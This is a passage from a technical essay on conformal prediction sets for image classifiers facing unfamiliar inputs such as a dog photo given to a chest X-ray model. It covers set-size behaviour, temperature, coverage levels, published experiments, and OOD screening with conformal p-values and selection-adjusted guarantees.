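| 1 | 15,668 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2–3 | 2,578 | 2.6 | 15.7 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 4–6 | 717 | 3.0 | 31.7 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| 7–10 | 334 | 2.9 | 41.0 | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| 11–100 | 622 | 2.7 | 57.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 |
| 101–1,000 | 81 | 2.4 | 96.7 | 19.1 | 4.7 |

APS sets were about 19 times as large for the hardest images as for the easiest. With the heaviest penalty, the ratio was just over two. LAC sets were slightly smaller for the hardest images than for moderately hard ones, and none of the LAC sets in the last three rows contained the true label.

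Angelopoulos and colleagues defend the penalty by noting that even the long APS sets contained the true label for only 23% of the hardest images. If a list of 97 labels usually lacks the true one, cutting it to 19 loses little. I accept this argument for in-distribution images, but an out-of-distribution image has no correct label, so only the length of its list is useful.

That length also depends on how developers tune the penalty. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to make sets as small as possible on held-out familiar images, and Huang and colleagues did the same for SAPS.

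### Temperature

Many engineers apply temperature scaling before the conformal step because they assume more accurate probabilities lead to better sets. In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that temperature scaling usually makes APS and RAPS sets larger. With a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-100, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.79 to 3.62 percentage points, but the average APS set grew from 4.91 labels to 6.69 and the average RAPS set from 2.56 to 3.58, while coverage stayed at 90%. Five other ways of improving the probabilities also enlarged the sets at 90% coverage.

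When Xi and colleagues reduced the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 for VGG16, an ImageNet network, the average APS set shrank from about 20 labels to 5. A low temperature moves probability towards the top labels, so the running totals climb faster. Xi and colleagues proved that lowering the temperature raises the non-randomised APS score of every label, and derived an upper bound on the average set size that falls as the temperature falls. At temperatures below about 0.2, the computer rounded some small probabilities to zero and the sets grew again.

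Dabah and Tirer found the same pattern. For their CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, temperature scaling enlarged the average APS set from 5.31 labels to 9.14. More even coverage across classes partly offset this increase. In the 5% of classes whose coverage was furthest from 90%, the average deviation fell from 12.6 percentage points to 9.0.

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the direction of the adjustment matters, because calibration softens the output of an overconfident network but sharpens that of an underconfident one. SAPS behaves differently from APS and RAPS. With SAPS, Huang and colleagues got the smallest sets for a ResNet-152 at a temperature of 1.3, which also gave the best-calibrated probabilities.

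Neither Xi and colleagues nor Dabah and Tirer found that temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, had a clear effect on LAC. The reason is that conformal sets depend only on the order of the scores. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the probabilities but not that order. With more classes the order can change, but apparently not by much.

Lowering the temperature can also shrink the sets for stray images, which removes some of the remaining warning. At $T = 0.5$, the output for the knee image becomes 0.547 and 0.432, with 0.007 for each of the other labels. Even if recalibration raises the APS threshold from 0.92 to 0.98, the knee's set shrinks from three labels to two. Xi and colleagues propose ConfTS, which chooses the temperature to make sets smaller. This is sensible for familiar images, but it gives no protection against smaller sets for stray ones.

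A higher temperature can enlarge the prediction set for the dog image. At $T = 2$, the top probability falls to 0.74 and the others rise to 0.065 each, so APS with a threshold of 0.90 returns three labels. It would return the same set for a real X-ray with the same output.

### Lowering alpha

A hospital worried about overconfident sets might ask for 99% coverage instead of 90%. This lets more labels pass, but it loosens the threshold by the same amount for every image.

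With LAC, a lower $\alpha$ means a lower cutoff. When the cutoff reaches 0.2, the blank exposure's set goes from empty to all five labels. At 0.05, the knee's set also contains all five. The dog's set stays at one label until the cutoff reaches 0.0075, when the other four enter together. At that cutoff, the set for a real X-ray also includes every diagnosis the network gives at least a 0.75% chance.

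With plain APS, raising the threshold from 0.92 to 0.97 is harmful for the dog image because it replaces an empty set with {tuberculosis}. Raising it further adds a second label at 0.9775, and the set has three labels at 0.99. At these thresholds, an image with a top probability of 0.999 would still get no more than one label.

Lowering $\alpha$ also removes the empty sets that LAC can produce for anomalies. Sadinle and colleagues illustrate this with three overlapping classes in two dimensions, using the same error level for each. At an error level of 0.2, points in a region between the classes get empty sets. This region shrinks at 0.1 and is gone at 0.05, where more points get several labels.

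Raising the coverage level also enlarges the sets for familiar images. Akhavan Attar and colleagues report that APS sets on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images average 3.17 labels at 90% coverage, 6.91 at 95%, 13.29 at 97.5% and 25.79 at 99%. At 99%, the average familiar image gets about a quarter of all the labels, so a large set no longer stands out as a warning.

If $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, or about 0.001 with 1,000 calibration examples, the threshold is infinite. The prediction set then contains all five labels for the dog image and for every real X-ray.

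## What experiments show about set size on unfamiliar inputs

The examples of the dog, the blank exposure and the knee X-ray show what the conformal step can do with an unfamiliar image, but measuring how often it happens requires experiments. Akhavan Attar and colleagues judge sets for inputs of no known class by their size instead of their coverage, and they state two desired properties.

The first is that OOD inputs should produce a visible sign of uncertainty. Either empty sets should be far more common on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, where they should hardly occur, or the non-empty sets should be larger on average:

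$$P_{\text{OOD}}(C(X)=\emptyset) \gg P_{\text{ID}}(C(X)=\emptyset) \approx 0 \quad\text{or}\quad E_{\text{OOD}}\,|C(X)| > E_{\text{ID}}\,|C(X)|$$

The second is that small, non-empty sets should be rare on OOD inputs. For a small number $k$, such as 1 or 2, the predictor should minimise

$$P_{\text{OOD}}(1 \le |C(X)| \le k)$$

This second desideratum is closer to the actual harm, because a radiologist acts on the set for one image and never sees the average.

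### Average sizes on photographs of places

Akhavan Attar and colleagues calibrated a ResNet-56 network on CIFAR-100 and then gave it photographs of places from the Places365 dataset. The table shows the average number of labels per set, out of a possible 100.

| Score | CIFAR-100, 90% coverage | Places365, same threshold | CIFAR-100, 95% coverage | Places365, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
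| APS | 3.17 | 6.18 | 6.91 | 14.91 |
| RAPS | 3.13 | 3.70 | 8.17 | 8.95 |
| SAPS | 2.87 | 3.78 | 7.47 | 8.82 |

The average set size rises with all three scores, so they all meet the first desideratum in its weaker form. With APS it roughly doubles. With RAPS and SAPS it rises by less than one label at 90% coverage, as expected of scores designed to keep sets small. A single RAPS set would not reveal whether the average was 8.17 or 8.95. Reweighting the scores by free energy raised all six Places365 averages, by very different amounts.

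We also can't tell much from the averages about the second desideratum. An average of 3.70 could mean that every photograph got three or four labels, which would be fine for $k = 2$, or that 70% got one label and 30% got ten. But at most 37% of the photographs can have received ten or more labels, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 3.70.

Histograms of set size can show variation that an average hides. Akhavan Attar and colleagues include some for 95% coverage, but they identify the score as SAPS in the caption and RAPS in the text. They also use the histograms to compare a score with its energy-based version, not to count sets of one or two labels.

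Places365 isn't a pure test of unknown classes either, because it includes scenes of castles, bridges and forests, which are among the classes in CIFAR-100. For a photograph of a castle, {castle} is a correct answer, so some of the small sets may not be failures.

### How many stray images get exactly one label

In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) tested set size as a signal of distribution shift. One of their results lets us calculate the share of one-label sets. They used a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 and calibrated it on 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images. They then mixed the other 5,000 with 5,000 images from another source, and repeated this over ten random splits.

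Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a larger set than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A value below 50% means unfamiliar images tend to get smaller sets. The last column is an average over 75 combinations of kind and degree of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images. The last row uses low softmax confidence instead of set size.

| Signal | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Clothing | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
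|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC, 90% coverage | 29.6% | 19.5% | 17.2% | 41.4% |
| LAC, 95% | 53.6% | 54.3% | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| LAC, 99% | 82.8% | 92.1% | 95.4% | 65.3% |
| APS, 90% | 65.7% | 76.1% | 78.6% | 56.5% |
| APS, 95% | 71.3% | 82.8% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| APS, 99% | 83.3% | 92.7% | 96.6% | 65.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 85.5% | 92.1% | 94.1% | 68.6% |

With LAC at 90% coverage, every set in the test had either one label or none. As in the experiment by Dabah and Tirer, the network was more accurate than the coverage target required. Because only two sizes occur, the AUROC reveals how common each one was. Let $a$ be the share of familiar images with one label and $b$ the share of unfamiliar images with one label. The unfamiliar image has the larger set with probability $b(1-a)$, and the two tie with probability $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, so

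$$\text{AUROC} = b(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(b-a)$$

For the CIFAR-100 images, an AUROC of 29.6% means that $b$ is about 0.41 below $a$. Because coverage is about 90% and no set has more than one label, $a$ must be between about 0.90 and 1. Between 49% and 59% of the CIFAR-100 images therefore received exactly one label. The same calculation gives 29–39% for the house numbers and 24–34% for the clothing. These rates are high for a failure that should be rare under the second desideratum.

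The remaining unfamiliar images got empty sets. If a user treats an empty LAC set as the warning sign, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 images is 70.4% instead of 29.6%. But when Chau and colleagues added the top label to every empty set, every test image, familiar or not, had exactly one label, so the AUROC was 50% on every collection.

Filling the empty sets made little difference with APS, whose AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell from 65.7% to 65.1%. RAPS gave the same results as APS at 90% and 95% coverage, probably because its penalty started only after rank 5. SAPS was weaker, and its set size did not reach an AUROC of 71.4% on the CIFAR-100 images at any of the three coverage levels. Chau and colleagues caution that they tried only one setting of SAPS's weight.

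Set size is a much better signal of unfamiliar inputs at 99% coverage. Many unfamiliar images have less confident outputs than the dog photograph, and for these, raising the coverage level adds a second or third label to the set. Lowering $\alpha$ therefore helps more on average than it does for the dog photograph. Even so, set size did at best about as well as softmax confidence, as expected from a coarse summary of the same softmax output.

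Chau and colleagues try to recover what the summary loses. For every label they compute a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as high as the label's own score. The prediction set at level $\alpha$ contains the labels with p-values above $\alpha$. Two images can both get one label at $\alpha = 0.05$ even though the second label has a p-value of 0.04 for one image and 0.001 for the other. The full list of p-values defines a credal set, meaning a family of probability distributions compatible with them, and a wider family indicates more uncertainty. One measure of its width is

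$$\text{GH} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (\pi_{(j)} - \pi_{(j+1)}) \log_2 j$$

where $\pi_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge \pi_{(K)}$ are the sorted p-values, with the largest raised to 1 and $\pi_{(K+1)} = 0$. It averages the logarithm of the set size over all values of $\alpha$. If the other labels have p-values of zero, the two images score 0.04 and 0.001.

With LAC scores, this measure reached 86.2% on the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 82.8% for the best LAC set size. The entropy of the softmax output, which measures how spread out the output is, reached 85.7%, so entropy alone achieved most of the gain over set size.

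### Ambiguous cells and unfamiliar cells

In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) tested LAC, APS and RAPS on microscope images of cervical cells from a hospital in rural Kenya. Three networks sorted the images into four classes: normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion and artefact. At a target of 95% coverage, the average set on ordinary test images had between 1.60 and 2.47 labels, depending on the network and the score.

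Hagos and colleagues first use a simulation to show how APS should behave. They trained a network to 98.8% accuracy on three well-separated classes of points in a plane, then moved the test points towards each other in steps until the classes overlapped. As the classes overlapped, the sets grew to include the other classes. They also divided the points they had moved furthest into ten groups by distance from the centre of the other classes. Sets were larger in the groups closer to that centre, while points far from the class boundaries usually kept small sets.

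This is good behaviour, but it is a response to ambiguity, because the moved points landed between known classes, where the network had learned that more than one label was plausible. A picture of a dog is more like a point moved outwards, away from all three classes. The simulation didn't include such points, and the theorem of Hein and colleagues suggests that a ReLU network could become more confident on them.

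The real images showed a similar difference. To measure ambiguity, Hagos and colleagues compared the number of labels in each set with the number of different labels that four experts had given the same image. The agreement they report ranged from 57.5% for RAPS with one network to 92.9% for APS with another. (A set of the right size often had the wrong contents. Only 18% to 34% of the sets matched the experts' labels exactly.)

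To test unfamiliar inputs, Hagos and colleagues first added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images. The sets grew for ResNet-50, but not for ResNet-18 or EfficientNet-B0. They then tried images of bone marrow cells, which none of the networks had seen, and the sets grew only for EfficientNet-B0. Changing the conformal score did not change the pattern, and they conclude that the response depends on the features a network has learned. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that sets which grow for one kind of unfamiliar image will grow for another.

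These results are harder to interpret because an "artefact" class partly substitutes for "none of these". For a very noisy image, {artefact} would be a reasonable answer and {high-grade lesion} a dangerous one, but both sets contain one label, so set size doesn't distinguish them.

### When calibration makes a cautious network less cautious

So far, small sets on unfamiliar inputs have seemed to come mainly from the network, but calibration can also shrink them. *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction…* (Scemama and Kapusta, 2023) compares conformal sets with "credible sets", which are built without calibration by adding labels, most probable first, until their total probability reaches $1-\alpha$.

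Scemama and Kapusta call a network underconfident if its credible sets contain the true label more often than required on the calibration data. The conformal step corrects this by tightening the threshold used for every later input, which makes the sets smaller. If the network is overconfident, the conformal step loosens the threshold and the sets grow.

The network gives the knee X-ray probabilities of 45%, 40%, 5%, 5% and 5%, so a 95% credible set contains four labels. If the network is so underconfident that a total of 80% is enough to cover 95% of the calibration images, the conformal set contains only two.

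Scemama and Kapusta measured the effect on images that still had valid labels, so they could measure coverage. On CIFAR-10, with a 95% target, an ordinary network's credible sets covered 88% of the calibration images. Those from three Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible settings of a network's weights, covered 99%. With LAC, calibration enlarged the ordinary network's average set from 1.38 labels to 2.12 and reduced the average for one Bayesian method, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, from 2.82 to 1.80.

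On damaged images, that loss of about one label lowered coverage by about 20 percentage points compared with the credible sets. Scemama and Kapusta found a similar result on CT scans of eleven organs, where they calibrated on slices from one viewing direction and tested on slices from another. With the same Bayesian method, the LAC sets again had about one label fewer than the credible sets, and their coverage was about 21 points lower. For the ordinary network, APS added about 0.3 labels and raised coverage by about 10 points.

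The experiments suggest that if the top priority is capturing the true label on unknown OOD inputs, it is generally better to use the Bayesian methods without conformal calibration. Doing so gives up the guarantee on familiar inputs and sometimes produces very large sets. One of the Bayesian methods averaged 4.96 labels out of ten on familiar images. Most networks in use are overconfident, though, and conformal calibration should enlarge their sets on both familiar and OOD images.

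### Long sets that helped people

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues got a much more encouraging result in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). They built RAPS sets, calibrated to 95% coverage, from a network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their OOD inputs were ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial blur, snow or frost, so every image still had a correct label.

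They called an image easy if the network gave its true label a probability of at least about 49%, and hard otherwise. For hard images, the median set had 15 labels before the damage and between 41 and 63 after it, depending on the type of damage. For easy images, the median was one label before and one or two after. Small sets on the easy images are no cause for concern, because the network still recognised the object. A photograph that the network confidently mistook for something else would count as hard, and at least half of the hard images got long sets. (A median doesn't show how short the others were.)

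Zhang and colleagues then recruited 600 people to label 16 images each, 12 of them damaged. Participants saw no prediction, the network's top label, its top ten labels or the RAPS set. On undamaged images, the RAPS sets were no better than the top label or the top ten labels, and sometimes led to lower accuracy. On damaged images, people were slightly more accurate with the RAPS sets than with either of those displays.

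This happened even though the sets were very large. They averaged about 17 labels for easy damaged images and 61 for hard ones, compared with 11 and 30 for undamaged images, according to a blog post by Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers. The team chose the 80 test images to balance difficulty and set size, so these averages do not describe damaged images in general.

The sets probably helped because they often contained the true label. For the hard damaged images with the longest sets, the RAPS sets included the true label in 90% of cases, while the network's top ten labels included it in 20%. A person who suspects that a blurred shape is a bird can search a long list for the right kind. But when a classifier for cervical lesions is given a bone marrow cell, none of its labels is correct, so a long set could help the user only as a warning.

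The study also provides little evidence about small, wrong sets, because coverage stayed above 80% across the damaged images, while the top label alone was right for 43%. Hullman says the team would have had to cherry-pick heavily to make the conformal sets fail as badly as the top label did. Zhang and colleagues found that people tended to rely too much on predictions, even poorly calibrated ones, which suggests that a small, wrong set would mislead at least some of them.

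### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in the kind of shift they used, but artificial damage does not always produce large sets. In the tests by Chau and colleagues, damaged images were harder to detect from set size than house numbers or clothing. Chau and colleagues averaged over 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the five kinds that hurt accuracy most, at the highest severity. Severe damage probably removes the features the network relies on, which spreads its softmax scores more evenly across classes, while mild damage leaves many outputs confident.

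The number of classes also matters. With 1,000 classes, a set can be too long to be mistaken for certainty. With four classes, a set can have at most four labels, and ordinary ambiguous images may get three. The accurate ten-class network needed only one label per image to reach 90% coverage, so its LAC sets could not grow beyond one label.

Set size also depends on the score and its settings, so the score's name alone is not enough to predict it. Zhang and colleagues used RAPS, the same score whose sets barely changed in size on the photographs of places. But some of their sets had more than 100 labels while others had one, so the penalty on long sets must have been light. The coverage level can matter even more, as the change from 90% to 99% shows for LAC.

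On this evidence, sets usually get larger on average when inputs are unfamiliar, but individual unfamiliar images still often get small ones. In the best-documented case, about half of CIFAR-100 images got small sets under LAC, and every image does if the software fills empty sets. That rate comes from one network at one coverage level, so it would be wrong to apply it to a hospital. The bone marrow test was the only one of these experiments to use medical images from outside the classifier's subject, and its sets did not grow for two of the three networks.

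## Screening inputs before predicting

Set size alone leaves many unfamiliar images undetected, especially when the network is confident about them. A more direct safeguard is to check whether an image resembles familiar data before building a set for it. The check needs an OOD detector, which is a function $D(x)$ that gives higher values to more unfamiliar inputs, and a cutoff $\tau$:

1. Compute $D(x)$ for the new input.
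2. If $D(x) > \tau$, abstain. Return no prediction and send the input to a person or another system.
3. Otherwise, compute the nonconformity score of every label and return $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}\}$.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues describe this pipeline and say that their energy-based scores are most useful where no detector is available. They mention returning an empty set as one way to abstain. A separate message such as "not recognised as a chest X-ray" would be clearer, because LAC and plain APS also return empty sets for other reasons.

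### What the detector measures

The simplest detector score is one minus the top softmax probability, $1 - p_{(1)}(x)$. It is a weak choice here because it uses the same softmax output as the conformal step. The dog photograph scores 0.03. With a cutoff that 5% of proper X-rays exceed, the screen would reject the photograph only if at least 95% of proper X-rays had a top probability above 97%. The blank exposure scores 0.8 and would probably be rejected, but LAC already returned an empty set for it.

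ODIN is a refinement of this score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, use it as their detector. It applies a temperature to the softmax function and then changes every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$w(x) = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{(1)}(x)\big), \qquad D(x) = 1 - p_{(1)}(w(x))$$

ODIN relies on the empirical observation that this change tends to raise the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It can therefore separate two images with the same softmax output if the change affects them differently. It still ignores the overall level of the logits, so it only partly fixes the weakness of softmax scores.

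Free energy retains the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. This helps detect unfamiliar images that trigger only a weak response in the network, but not those whose final features match those of a familiar image.

Feature distance looks at the hidden features $h$ instead of the logits. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

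where $\mu$ is the average feature vector of familiar inputs and $\Sigma$ describes how their features vary together. A departure counts for more in a direction where familiar inputs vary little. Another version measures the distance to the nearest familiar examples. Either can react to an unusual combination of features that happens to produce ordinary logits, although neither can recover information that earlier layers have filtered out.

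No score is best in every setting. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on text given to a language model. In one test, Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect while softmax confidence and free energy did little better than chance, but the other two scores both beat it on some short customer requests.

### Fixing the false rejection rate

Engineers often choose the cutoff by trying several values on validation data. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) points out that energy cutoffs chosen this way have no formal guarantee on new inputs. Conformal prediction can provide such a guarantee for familiar inputs, using the same ranking argument used to build the prediction sets.

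Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the method in detail. The hospital computes the detector score of $n$ familiar images that it did not use to train the detector. A new image then gets the p-value

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : D(x_i) \ge D(x)\}}{n+1}$$

which is roughly the share of familiar images that look at least as unfamiliar as the new one. The screen flags the image if $u(x) \le r$. If the new image is also familiar, its rank among the $n+1$ scores is random, so the probability of a false rejection is at most $r$.

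With 999 calibration images and $r = 0.05$, the screen flags an image if at most 49 of them score at least as high as it does, which is the same as setting $\tau$ to the 50th largest calibration score. The method needs no labels or examples of unfamiliar images, but it needs at least 19 familiar ones to flag anything at 5%, because no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$.

The guarantee covers only familiar images. If $D$ were a random number, the screen would still flag 5% of proper X-rays as intended, but it would catch only 5% of dog pictures. Even a detector that ranks inputs fairly well can be useless at a given cutoff. In one test by Li and colleagues, the familiar inputs were newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar ones came from a collection of sentence pairs. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.84, yet at the calibrated cutoff it flagged essentially none of the unfamiliar text.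 This can happen when unfamiliar inputs score higher than most familiar ones but not higher than the top few percent.

Li and colleagues want to stop a language model from answering unsupported requests, such as a medical question sent to a shop's order-tracking assistant. Their detector, SCOPE, is a logistic regression on the hidden features of one layer, so the system can refuse a request before the model starts writing an answer. They use examples of unsupported requests to train the detector and pick the layer, but only supported requests to set the cutoff. SCOPE doesn't produce prediction sets for the requests it accepts.

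### What the 5% averages over

Like coverage, a false rejection rate of 5% is an average. If children make up 5% of a hospital's patients, the screen could meet its target while rejecting every child's X-ray and no adult's.

The rate also varies between calibration sets. With 999 images, one hospital's long-run rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. Bates and colleagues therefore construct adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment can make the screen less sensitive to unfamiliar images.

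The p-values of different new images are also correlated, because they share one calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new image looks a little more unfamiliar than it should, as Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The correlation is weak for any two images, but its effect adds up over a large batch. Bates and colleagues considered Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into one test of whether a batch contains any outliers. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time.

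They also proved that a standard procedure called Benjamini–Hochberg keeps its guarantee on average despite the dependence between the p-values. The procedure uses a whole batch of images to pick a cutoff that limits the expected share of flagged images that are in fact familiar. A hospital that reviews its flagged images by hand may care more about this share than about the false rejection rate.

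SCOPE includes a different kind of batch test, for inputs that arrive one at a time. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after each input. Suppose the detector rejects 5% of familiar inputs, and the operator wants to notice traffic with a rejection rate of 50%. Each rejection multiplies the score by $0.5/0.05 = 10$, and each acceptance multiplies it by $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$. If the chance of rejection never exceeds 5%, an alarm set to go off at a score of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so, however long the stream runs. That condition isn't certain to hold, because calibration keeps the rate at 5% only on average. In practice, no detector raised the alarm in more than about 2% of ordinary streams. A hospital could use such a test to detect a faulty scanner or a skipped preprocessing step.

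### Strays in the calibration data

This screening assumes that the calibration images are all familiar, but a hospital archive may already contain some mislabelled knee X-rays. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that such contamination usually makes the screen too lenient, so that it flags fewer familiar images than the target allows but also misses more outliers.

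The loss can be large even with a perfect detector. Suppose 50 of the 999 calibration images are stray knee X-rays, and the detector scores every knee X-ray higher than any chest X-ray. At $r = 0.01$, the screen flags a new image only if at most nine calibration images score at least as high. A new knee X-ray is equally likely to take any rank among the 51 knee X-rays, so the screen flags it with probability 10/51, or about 20%.

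If the strays instead tend to score lower than proper X-rays, the hospital may reject more familiar images than it planned.

### Coverage among the accepted inputs

Screening also changes which familiar inputs receive prediction sets. Suppose a hospital calibrates its conformal predictor on unscreened X-rays and later puts a detector in front of it. The original guarantee covers all familiar X-rays together, but the radiologist now sees sets only for the accepted ones. If $r$ is the false rejection rate, then

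$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{P(\text{miss and accepted})}{P(\text{accepted})} \le \frac{\alpha}{1-r}$$

The numerator is at most $\alpha$ because the misses among accepted inputs are a subset of all misses. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is 0.053 for a false rejection rate of 5% and 0.071 for a rate of 30%. In a thousand familiar X-rays, the miss rate reaches the second bound if the detector rejects 300 and all 50 misses fall among the other 700.

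This worst case requires a detector that rejects only images whose sets were correct. Most detectors tend to reject hard images, which improves coverage among the rest. If 30 of the 50 misses are among the 300 rejected images, miscoverage among the accepted ones falls to 20 in 700, or 2.9%. That is safer than the hospital asked for, but the sets are larger than they need to be.

Plain APS can come closer to the worst case because its empty sets for the most confident outputs count as misses. A detector based on softmax confidence accepts the images with these outputs, so it keeps the misses and removes images with less confident outputs, many of which had sets that contained the true label.

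Screening the calibration data too can restore the original guarantee. The hospital first fixes the detector and its cutoff, using training data or a separate collection. It then applies the same screen to the labelled calibration X-rays and sets $\hat{q}$ to the $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score among the $m$ that pass. If 700 of 1,000 pass and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\hat{q}$ is the 666th smallest score.

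A fixed screen applies the same rule to every image, regardless of what the other images look like. The calibration images that pass, and any new familiar image that passes, are therefore all draws from the accepted part of the familiar distribution. They are exchangeable, so coverage among accepted familiar inputs is again at least $1-\alpha$. Keeping the two collections separate is easy because the detector's cutoff requires no labels. The hospital can use unlabelled X-rays for the cutoff and save the labelled ones for the conformal step.

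### When the calibration data also shape the screen

The argument fails if someone tunes the detector on the calibration images that later determine $\hat{q}$. As an extreme example, suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration X-rays are hard, meaning that their true labels have higher nonconformity scores than those of the other 900. A badly overfitted detector memorises these 100 images, rejects them and accepts everything else. The remaining 900 are all easy, so calibration at $\alpha = 0.05$ sets a low threshold that covers 95% of easy images. But 10% of new X-rays are also hard, and the detector accepts them because they are not among the 100 it memorised. None of their prediction sets contains the true label, so coverage drops to $0.9 \times 0.95$, or 85.5%.

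The screen was tuned on the calibration images but not on the new image, so they are no longer exchangeable after screening. Real tuning does less damage than memorisation, but we can't work out how much less from the guarantee.

In *Beyond Confidence: Adaptive Abstention in Dual-Threshold Conformal Prediction* (2025), Kumar, Darabi and colleagues describe a system that screens inputs from the cameras and laser scanners of autonomous vehicles. Its nonconformity score is the negative log of the softmax probability. One threshold on this score determines the prediction set, and a second determines when to abstain. They choose the second threshold on the calibration set to maximise the difference between the rates of correct and incorrect abstention.

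On images with artificial rain, fog, snow or motion blur, the system abstained more often as the damage got worse. On CIFAR-100, the abstention rate rose from 27% under the mildest motion blur to 58% under the strongest. Coverage still fell from 92% to 77% in the same test. For three-dimensional scans in fog, it fell from 92% to 70%, although the text gives 84.5% as the lowest value for such scans. Most of this drop probably comes from the damage rather than the tuning, since no conformal guarantee applies to damaged images. The abstention threshold also has the same weakness as other softmax-based scores, because the dog's top label scores only $-\log 0.97 \approx 0.03$ and so looks like a clear case.

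### Repairing the guarantee after selection

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, found a general repair. Their method, JOMI, asks of each calibration example whether it could have taken the new input's place. It works as follows for a new input that the screen has accepted:

1. Swap calibration example $i$ with the new input, so that the new input belongs to the calibration set and example $i$ is the new one.
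2. Run the whole screening procedure again, including any tuning.
3. If the screen accepts example $i$ in its new role, put it in the reference set.
4. After doing this for every $i$, compute the conformal threshold from the reference set only.

If the tuning uses labels, the new input also needs a label for the swap, so one repeats the procedure for each candidate label.

In the memorisation example, each of the 100 hard X-rays would pass the screen if it arrived as a new image, because the detector would not have memorised it. All 100 therefore return to the reference set, the threshold goes back up, and coverage returns to 95%.

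Jin and Ren proved that the resulting sets contain the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, given that the screen accepted the input. Without ties, this probability exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most the average of $1/(1+R)$, where $R$ is the size of the reference set. For 700 examples, that is about 0.14 percentage points. The proof requires that the order of the calibration examples doesn't affect the screen, and that the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples before screening. The guarantee therefore covers familiar inputs that the screen accepts, but not a dog that it accepts by mistake.

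The repair can require a lot of computation. With 1,000 calibration images, a detector that trains on them would need 1,000 new training runs for every accepted input. In the most common case, however, the detector is fixed and the calibration data determine only its cutoff, as a quantile of their detector scores. Jin and Ren show that the reference set is then the calibration examples that fall strictly on the accepted side of the cutoff, so no reruns are necessary.

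Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) state in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that exchangeability fails when the cutoff comes from the calibration data alone. This seems to contradict the statement above, but the two are consistent because they concern rules that treat the example whose score sets the cutoff differently. Xu, Guo and Wei's rule accepts that example, while the strict rule of Jin and Ren leaves it out. The swap test excludes it, because moving it out of the calibration set shifts the cutoff just enough to reject it. With a simple quantile cutoff, the first rule therefore wrongly includes only one calibration example, which does far less harm than in the memorisation case.

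Xu and colleagues offer two solutions of their own. The first, SCRC-T, recomputes the cutoff for every new input and includes the new input's own score in the calculation. The screen then treats all $n+1$ examples alike, and those it accepts remain exchangeable. The second, SCRC-I, computes the cutoff once. It keeps all the calibration examples but counts a miss only if the screen accepts the example. Let $\xi$ be a cautious lower estimate of the share of familiar inputs that pass. SCRC-I chooses the conformal threshold so that

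$$P(\text{miss and accepted}) \le \alpha\,\xi$$

The probability of acceptance is at least $\xi$ if the estimate is correct, so dividing by it gives a miscoverage of at most $\alpha$ among accepted inputs. The same division produced $\alpha/(1-r)$, but here the method allows for it in advance. The estimate is the observed acceptance rate minus a margin of $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated risk that the estimate is too high. With $n = 1{,}000$ examples and $\delta = 0.1$, an observed rate of 70% gives an estimate of 66.1%.

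The two versions gave nearly identical results on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of retinas graded for diabetic damage. With a target error of 10% and an acceptance rate of 70%, SCRC-I had an error of about 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and 9.4% on the retinas. Accepted images had much smaller sets than rejected ones. Of the selection scores Xu and colleagues compared, free energy and the entropy of the softmax output led to the smallest sets, and the gap between the top two probabilities led to the largest.

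This screen, however, is meant to set aside familiar images that are hard for the network to classify, so that the prediction sets for the remaining images can be short. The experiments did not include unfamiliar images. With any of the softmax-based scores, the dog photograph would count as easy, pass the screen and receive a short set.

### Selection by the user

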